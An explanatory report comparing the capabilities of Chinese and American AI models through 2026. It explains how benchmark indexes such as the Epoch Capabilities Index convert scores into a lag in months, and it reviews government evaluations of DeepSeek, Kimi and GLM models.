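# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what has been claimed about the gap

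## What is being compared, and in what units

The most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and the American models have led since at least 2023. Estimates made in 2026 put their lead at anywhere from a little over one month to most of a year. Some of that spread is real uncertainty, but much of it arises because people use "gap" for different comparisons and state the results in different units.

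### The developers

The main American developers are Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT, the models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Meta, Amazon, xAI, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi also build large models. Analysts usually assign a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Lambert and Brand (2026) follow this convention in *The ATOM Report* but call it an imperfect proxy, since it ignores the nationality of the people who did the work.

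A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and "the US frontier" is the best American model released by then. Developers can use a model internally before releasing it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Developers rarely disclose when internal use began, so almost everyone who measures the gap works from public releases. A country's frontier can also depend on one or two companies. In the summer of 2026, scaling01 found that Google had already fallen behind the best Chinese models on one popular index, while Anthropic and OpenAI had not.

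At the start of December 2026, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 368 on the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis places models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest of any model with downloadable weights. In late October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed an American flagship, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the firm's Intelligence Index.

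### Open versus closed, and China versus the United States

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, and it is an open-weight model because anyone with enough storage can download them from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The term "open-weight" requires less than "open source" does. Lambert and Brand apply it to any model with downloadable weights, whatever the license and however little the developer discloses about training. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface (API).

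Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the frontier American ones are closed, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. But Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, while OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Google those of its Gemma models and Amazon those of Ergo.

Because of this pattern, studies of open models often stand in for studies of China, but the two comparisons are different. "Open versus closed" compares the best downloadable model from any country with the best closed one. "China versus US" compares the best Chinese model, downloadable or not, with the best American one. The two are equivalent only while the best downloadable model is Chinese and no Chinese company has a better one behind an API. Lambert and Brand date the first condition to December 2024, when China's best open model overtook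 America's. Before then, a figure for open models might have had little to do with China. Raschka's list, for example, includes a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model.

The distinction is easy to miss today because the leading American open model is so far behind. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Amazon's model had been closer to the frontier than Moonshot's, the open-weight lag would have been shorter without any change in Chinese models.

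The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Raschka, who was tracking open weights, counts from the November date and gets a gap of 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. The October date makes more sense for comparing countries, and it gives a gap of 52 days.

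Epoch AI has published both kinds of estimate, and they differ. Its China–US comparison, with data to about the end of 2025, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its *Open-weight models* page puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For the four-month figure, an open model has caught up once the closed model is not significantly better. Epoch AI notes that the lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher.

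### Looking backward and looking forward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated break-ins. Some testers keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. An index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one of the better-known indexes.

A gap in scores can be converted into months by finding when the leader had the follower's current score, or by estimating when the follower will reach the leader's. Suppose an American company releases models that score 40 in January, 50 in April and 70 in October, and the best Chinese model in October scores 50. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the American company reached 50 in April. The forward-looking lag is the time the Chinese company will need to climb from 50 to 70, which is ten months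 if it gains two points a month and five months if it gains four.

The six-month figure is a matter of record if one accepts the scores. The five-month and ten-month figures are forecasts that depend on assumptions about chips, talent and luck. Most people who quote a gap in months mean the backward-looking lag, and "lag" on its own means that here.

The two gaps are easy to confuse. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in mid-July 2026, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on the ECI. The same author extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and projected that each would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December. That is a forward-looking gap of 8.6 to 8.8 months, counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. From mid-July, the projected wait was only a little over five months, about the same as the backward-looking gap. Reading the longer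 figure as "China needs another nine months" would overstate that wait by almost four months.

A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, although its score had not changed.

### Five units

Officials and journalists tend to state the gap in months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. This figure is easy to grasp, but it depends on how fast the leader has been improving as well as on how capable the follower is. If American progress speeds up, the same difference in ability equals fewer months.

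Other results are reported in percentage points. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a government test of hacking ability, 44 points below the 76.2 percent average of the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Converting that gap into months would require knowing when an American model last scored 32 percent on the same test.

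Percentage points also mean different things at different places on the scale. A model that improves from 50 to 59 percent gains nine points, as does one that improves from 90 to 99. But the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise from 1 to about 1.4 in the first case and from 9 to 99 in the second. For the hacking test, if we treat each score as the chance of solving a typical task, the odds are roughly 0.5 for Kimi K3 and 3.2 for the American average, nearly seven times as high. For this reason, statisticians often work with odds when combining easy and hard tests.

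A model's points depend on how the index is built. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index but 55 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations, according to the organization's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. The estimated gap in months also depends on the index. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but, by scaling01's calculation, only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index.

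Some writers turn index points into a percentage, which is worse. In October 2026 the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Whether 3 percent is small depends on where the scale has its zero. On the ECI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has about 126 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, about 159, so GPT-4 is only 21 percent behind despite three years of major advances. A 3 percent gap at the top of that scale would be about five points, or some four months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI estimates the ECI frontier has risen since September 2024.

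Even that conversion is rough, since different methods give different results for the same gap on the same index over the same period. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight ECI points. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months. Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison gives four months, or six under the stricter rule for a tie. The institute also likens the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

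The last unit, and the furthest from capability, is the ratio of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI's data include an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On those numbers, OpenAI used about eleven times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it.

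An elevenfold difference in compute does not mean an elevenfold difference in anything a user would notice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers with less compute narrow the gap by improving their own algorithms and data, copying the leaders' innovations, or training on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying and distillation mainly help them catch up, but to pass the frontier they would need better algorithms and data of their own.

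### What people mean by "the race"

The units are harder to interpret because sources don't all compare the same thing. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), a news report on the launch of Kimi K3, starts with Chinese models trailing by "just a few months." It then covers prices, deployment in Chinese businesses and military dominance, and by the end the "neck-and-neck race" is about stock market investors. Each is a fair subject, but a country can be ahead in one and well behind in another.

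Benchmarks measure model capability, though imperfectly. Chips are a separate comparison, in which the American lead is larger. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese developers in 2025 as still eager for Nvidia processors, mostly versions with performance reduced enough to comply with US export controls. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips that year, which Epoch AI judged too few to train models at the largest scale.

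China is ahead in adoption, at least of open models. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones, with China passing the United States in the summer of 2025. As they acknowledge, automated systems inflate such counts, and the counts leave out closed models. Most of the Chinese downloads are of Alibaba's Qwen models, and small models account for much of Qwen's total. A developer who wants a free model that runs on one cheap processor has little reason to care which country has the most capable models, so the download figures are weak evidence about that.

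Most politicians presumably care most in the end about military and economic use, which is the hardest to measure. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, argued that the spread of AI through an economy would very likely do more than innovation to decide the "winner," and found it unclear which country was ahead in spreading it. The company put Chinese models three to six months behind at the time and thought the practical value of the American lead was probably eroding. DW attributes nearly the opposite view to Washington, that whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily and economically for years. The two views differ on whether a lead of some months at the frontier can be turned into a lasting advantage, and no benchmark can settle that. NIST, the US government's standards agency, which houses CAISI, lists the capabilities of AI systems,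 the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition as separate things for CAISI to assess.

This report compares the capability of models. Chips are relevant as evidence because the supply of computing power limits what a developer can train, and so affects whether a small lag can stay small. Adoption and military or economic use matter mainly when someone cites them as proof that Chinese models have caught up.

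That leaves two questions. The first is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and how much the answer depends on the method. The second is whether people who made early close-race claims had evidence for them at the time. A close-race claim is a public statement that China is level with the United States in AI, nearly level, or about to overtake it. People were making such claims well before January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and much of the world first noticed Chinese AI.

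## How benchmark scores become a lag in months

Estimating that a Chinese model is five months behind takes two steps. The first is to measure how capable each model is, and the second is to find when American models were equally capable. The ECI is one of the better-documented attempts at the first step. Epoch AI publishes the scores with their dates and margins of error, so anyone can redo the second.

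### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. When it is new, most models score close to zero. A few years or sometimes months later, the best models score close to 100 percent, and their scores no longer show which is better. Testers also skip most combinations of model and benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to combine the results despite these problems. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

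Their approach resembles item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from who solved what. Two students who sat different exams can still be compared if enough other students sat both. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models, and a whole benchmark plays the part of a question. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

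$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The logistic function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

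On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 per point, a model at 130 scores 12 percent, and models at 140, 145, 150 and 155 score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. Moving from 140 to 145 therefore adds 23 percentage points, but moving from 150 to 155 adds only seven. This is how the method allows for benchmarks on which models already score close to 100 percent.

A program estimates all these numbers together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The program uses no release dates or training compute figures, so a steady rise in capability over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

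The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Doubling both while halving the slopes changes nothing either. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by decree, and Epoch AI does it with two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Every other model is placed by

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

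The original fit by Ho and colleagues put the two models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

A score of 140 means nothing by itself, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. At that rate, an eight-point gap is about a threefold difference in task length.

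Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the index that is newer than the one in the paper. It treats each observed score as a random draw around a predicted score. Observed scores vary most when the prediction is near 50 percent and least when it is near 0 or 100 percent. The two anchor models have no margin of error because their scores on the index are fixed by definition. The interval around any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two. CAISI used a variant of the same approach, with its own choice of tests, to estimate a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

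### Three ways to count the months

DeepSeek-R1 is a good worked example because it scored between two American models that are easy to date. The scores below are from Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

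The simplest rule measures the lag from the release of the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese one. For R1 that is OpenAI's o1, released 34 days earlier, which makes the lag 1.1 months. This rule tends to understate the lag. R1 scored three points lower than o1, and an American company could presumably have released a model exactly as good as R1 a while before o1, but none did, so the lag is counted only from o1's release.

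To deal with this, the lag can be given as a range that also counts from the last American record-holder to score below R1. That was o1-mini, released 130 days (4.3 months) before R1. The best American score passed R1's at some point between o1-mini's release and the later American release, 1.1 months before R1, so the lag is between 1.1 and 4.3 months. The range is wide because OpenAI's best score rose six points in a single step.

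The third way is to fit a line through the record-setting models and find when it reaches the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI's line starts with o1-mini and rises 14 points a year. It includes only American models because they hold all the records. The line reaches R1's score of 139.7 in mid-November 2024, which puts R1 2.2 months behind.

These figures are all less exact than they look. R1's interval overlaps with o1-mini's and stops just short of o1's, so R1 may have been no better than o1-mini, which was already four months old. Reading both ends of R1's interval off the trend line gives a lag of 1.3 to 4.3 months, not counting the uncertainty in the line itself.

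The scores also have to come from the same version of the data, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the May 2026 data and 161.7 in September's. Comparing a Chinese score from one version with an American score from the other could shift the lag by two months.

The same arithmetic works for later Chinese models. The table covers eight of the twelve that set a Chinese record between R1 and the end of the September data. The first rule gives the lower figure in each bracket.

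| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Bracket, months | Trend line, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 1.1–4.3 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | May 28, 2025 | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) | 5.3–8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 3.3–3.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 6.7–7.2 | 6.3 |
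| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) | 5.7–7.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.6 (151.9–155.6) | 5.2–6.0 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4–5.3 | 5.1 |

Kimi K3 has the highest Chinese score in this version, which predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the first rule, R1 was closer to the American frontier at release than any later model in the table. R1's update four months later was more than five months behind, because it still scored slightly lower than o1, which had come out more than five months earlier.

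The trend line sometimes gives a lag outside the bracket. For Kimi K2.6 it gives 7.6 months, while the bracket ends at 6.4. In October 2025 the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, was about two points below the line, so the line reached Kimi K2.6's score before any American model did. When the two disagree, the bracket is the better guide to what happened. The line is more useful for smoothing out the chance timing of releases and for guessing what comes next.

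### Epoch AI's own estimates

For its China–US comparison, Epoch AI looks at every day since 2023 on which both countries have a scored model. It takes the best Chinese model available that day, finds the American frontier model it had matched, and counts the time between the two. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. This method gives the average lag of seven months and the range of four to 14. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had ever held the top score or passed OpenAI's o3, which was then about eight months old.

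The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched the original GPT-4. Epoch AI counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is the long end of the bracket. The four-month minimum is consistent with this method, since R1 came 4.3 months after o1-mini. Counting from o1 instead would have made the minimum about one month. Averaging the lag over days also gives a longer figure than the lag at release, because the lag grows until the next Chinese record.

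The maximum lag, 14 months, shows that a lag in months is a poor measure of the size of a gap. It belongs to DeepSeek-V2, the Chinese model that matched GPT-4. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2 and R1 were each three points below the best American model of their day, yet R1 was only one to four months behind. The lags differ because American scores were rising at different speeds. Between March 2023 and the end of February 2024 the best American score rose by only 0.3 points, so a model slightly worse than the best was also slightly worse than a model more than a year old. By late 2024 the best American score was rising fast, and a three-point gap amounted to weeks or months.

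Epoch AI's two estimates for open-weight models use other rules. The October 2025 estimate, usually quoted as three months, is 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The matching difference in scores is seven points, with an interval from zero to 14. The estimate averages over score levels rather than over days, measuring how long after the closed models an open one reached each level. An open model counts as having reached a level once the difference is no longer statistically significant. By this measure, the gap closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened with o1-mini in September.

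The estimate of four months covers only January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averages the lag over days. To test whether an open model has caught up with a closed one, Epoch AI draws many random resamples of the benchmark scores, refits the index to each, and checks how often the open model comes out ahead. If it does so in at least 5 percent of the resamples, the closed model is not significantly better and Epoch AI counts the two as level. The lag is the time since the last day on which the best closed model was level with the open one. The estimate of three months used a different period, average and test for a tie, so the rise to four is weak evidence that the gap widened.

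### How eight points can be four months or seven

The open models trailed by an average of eight points in early 2026, with a 90 percent interval of seven to 11. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about seven months, but Epoch AI's day-by-day count gives four months.

Part of the difference could come from the rate at which frontier scores rise. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year since, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. At the earlier rate, an eight-point gap would equal a lag of about a year. At 13 points a year it equals 7.4 months, and at 18 it equals 5.3 months, which is still more than four.

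On April 23, 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4 points in the May data. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K2.6, had come out three days earlier and scores 151.6. Dividing the 7.8-point gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of 6.6 months.

The American frontier passed Kimi K2.6's score on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 points. That was 5.1 months before April 23. Division gave a longer lag because it assumes the frontier rose steadily by 14 points a year, but it rose in steps.

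Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are less than two points apart and their intervals overlap heavily, so a 5 percent test could well treat them as tied. If it does, Kimi K2.6 matches the closed frontier as it stood until GPT-5.2 Pro came out on December 11, and the lag falls to 4.4 months without any change in the models.

The rule for ties also accounts for most of the difference in the published figures. If an open model must score strictly higher, the four-month lag becomes six months, leaving only about one month that uneven progress could explain.

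The lenient rule is a reasonable way to estimate, cautiously, how recent an American model could be without our being able to say that it was better. But the noisier a model's score, the more models it ties with, and the shorter its lag. A Chinese model that hardly anyone has tested would therefore look closer to the frontier than the same model after thorough testing. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how much earlier American companies first had models as good as the best open models of early 2026.

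### Where the method is weak

Lack of data is a particular problem for Chinese models. Epoch AI normally requires at least four benchmark scores before it rates a model, and some prominent Chinese releases fell short. In the data behind the China–US comparison, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 have no ECI. Other Chinese models have an ECI too imprecise to be much use. In the September 2026 data, the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier. The interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released seven weeks later, is 2.3 points wide.

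Scores based on few results can change substantially. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 data and 140.6 in the September 2026 data, a revision equivalent to about five months. Scores also depend on whether versions of a model are counted separately. The older China–US data give the original DeepSeek-V3 and its March 2025 update a single score of 136.5, level with o1-mini. The May 2026 data score them separately, at 133.1 and 137.2, which puts the original well behind o1-mini.

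It is unclear whether all this makes the lag look too long or too short. In October 2025 Epoch AI thought the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because the newest open models did not yet have enough test results to be scored. By May 2026 it was warning that the published lag could be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and leading American companies do not always release their best models.

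The second weakness is that a single number represents many skills. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models, and on those with more than 25 it accounts for 71 percent. That is good for such a simple model, but its errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ECI predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Models from an American and a Chinese company could differ in the same way, so an overall lag of five months might combine a lag of two months in one skill with a lag of a year in another.

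*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to fix this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It starts from the observation that some tasks are trivial for humans but hard for models, which a single kind of difficulty can't explain. Comparing countries this way would produce four lags. It would also require more data per model, and data on Chinese models is already scarce.

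Estimates are also least certain for the most capable models. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so the program has little data for estimating their difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates it somewhat. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the top model in the September data, is 6.4 points wide, equal to five or six months of progress.

A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, raised the related objection that the index left out models from before 2023, so nobody had shown that it would stay consistent once models had maxed out today's benchmarks and new ones had replaced them. Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021. The rankings barely changed, and the biggest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but less so about the distances between them, which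 a lag depends on.

The last problem is that scores move in jumps. DeepSeek-V3 came out on December 26, 2024. It scores 133.1 points in the September data, which puts it between 3.4 and 6.2 months behind the American frontier. R1 followed 25 days later and scored 6.6 points higher. Measuring the lag at New Year would therefore have given a quite different picture of China's progress than measuring it at the end of January.

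Fitting a line through the Chinese models should smooth out the jumps, though there are few models to fit. A line through the twelve Chinese record-setters from R1 to Kimi K3 rises 10.7 points a year, or 12 if DeepSeek-V3 is included. Both rates are slower than the American 14, so the lag between the two countries' lines grows. If the Chinese line starts with R1, the lag goes from 3.4 months in January 2025 to 7.8 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out that July, because it scored three points above the Chinese line. It could have been a lucky release or the start of a faster trend, and one model is not enough to tell.

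## Tests of Chinese models by the US and British governments

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests on Chinese models, partly with tasks that developers have not seen. CAISI has estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and an overall lag of about six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI estimates the lag only in hacking ability, most recently at four to seven months.

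### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update of R1, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models much easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the May version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

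In December CAISI followed up with an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out on November 6. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
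| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The gains ranged from zero on Cybench to 14 points on CVE-Bench. The improvement from DeepSeek R1 to V3.1, released seven months later, was much larger.

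CAISI gave no lag in months for any of these models. It would have needed to test older American models to do so, since the four in its comparison dated from May to August 2025. The table still allows some rough bounds. On the three hacking and software tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Opus 4, which was more than five months old, so it lagged by more than five months there. On SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it beat all four American models, including GPT-5. The ECI's bracket of 6.7 to 7.2 months for Kimi K2 Thinking fits the hacking and software results much better than the mathematics result.

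### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, was CAISI's first to include an estimate of how far a Chinese model trailed American ones. It covered nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of the benchmarks were not public. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private.

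| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
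| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To get the overall rating, CAISI used a simpler relative of the ECI formula. It works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and each task has a difficulty but no slope:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

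Here $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. The fit also included older benchmarks and other models, for a total of 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI then converted capability to an Elo scale, like the one for rating chess players, on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so the ratio of their odds is

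$$10^{(1260-800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 percent of the time. Given CAISI's margins of error, 28 points either way for each model, the ratio between the two models' odds could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

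The gaps in the table look smaller than fourteen times the odds. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 79 percent against 46 percent is only about 4.4 times the odds. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks on some test 90 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on each task, would solve them 99 and 43 percent of the time. Their average scores would be 47.5 and 71 percent, which differ by a factor of only 2.7 in odds.

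CAISI left out the slope because the simpler formula was easy to use and predicted scores well. But without slopes, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten on every task, and the fit can't give less weight to tasks that are poor measures of ability. On PUMaC 2024, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent. The last few problems may be faulty or unusually hard, in which case the equal scores are poor evidence that the two models are equally good at mathematics.

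Among American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The best American score had therefore risen by about 460 points in those eight months, probably unevenly. Opus 4.6 came out in early February with a rating of 999. If it was near the frontier then, more than half of the rise came in the following two and a half months. A Chinese model with V4 Pro's rating would have been six months behind in February, but by less than half as many points as V4 Pro later was.

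DeepSeek's own test results showed a smaller gap. By CAISI's reading, they put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But in their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and trailed the frontier by about three to six months. In their internal tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's estimate was thus closer to CAISI's eight months than its test results implied. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of roughly seven months.

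### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025, a lag of 6.1 months. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released in early February, a lag of 4.3 months.

The scores hardly support the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six between April and June. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity for which CAISI published both models' results, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two. GLM-5.2 had a clear advantage only in cybersecurity, where it scored 39 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against V4 Pro's partly estimated 32. CAISI had also changed the tests, and the 15 benchmarks behind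 the newer ratings do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2's hacking ability and the new mix of tests may therefore explain most of why it resembled GPT-5.2 while V4 Pro resembled GPT-5.

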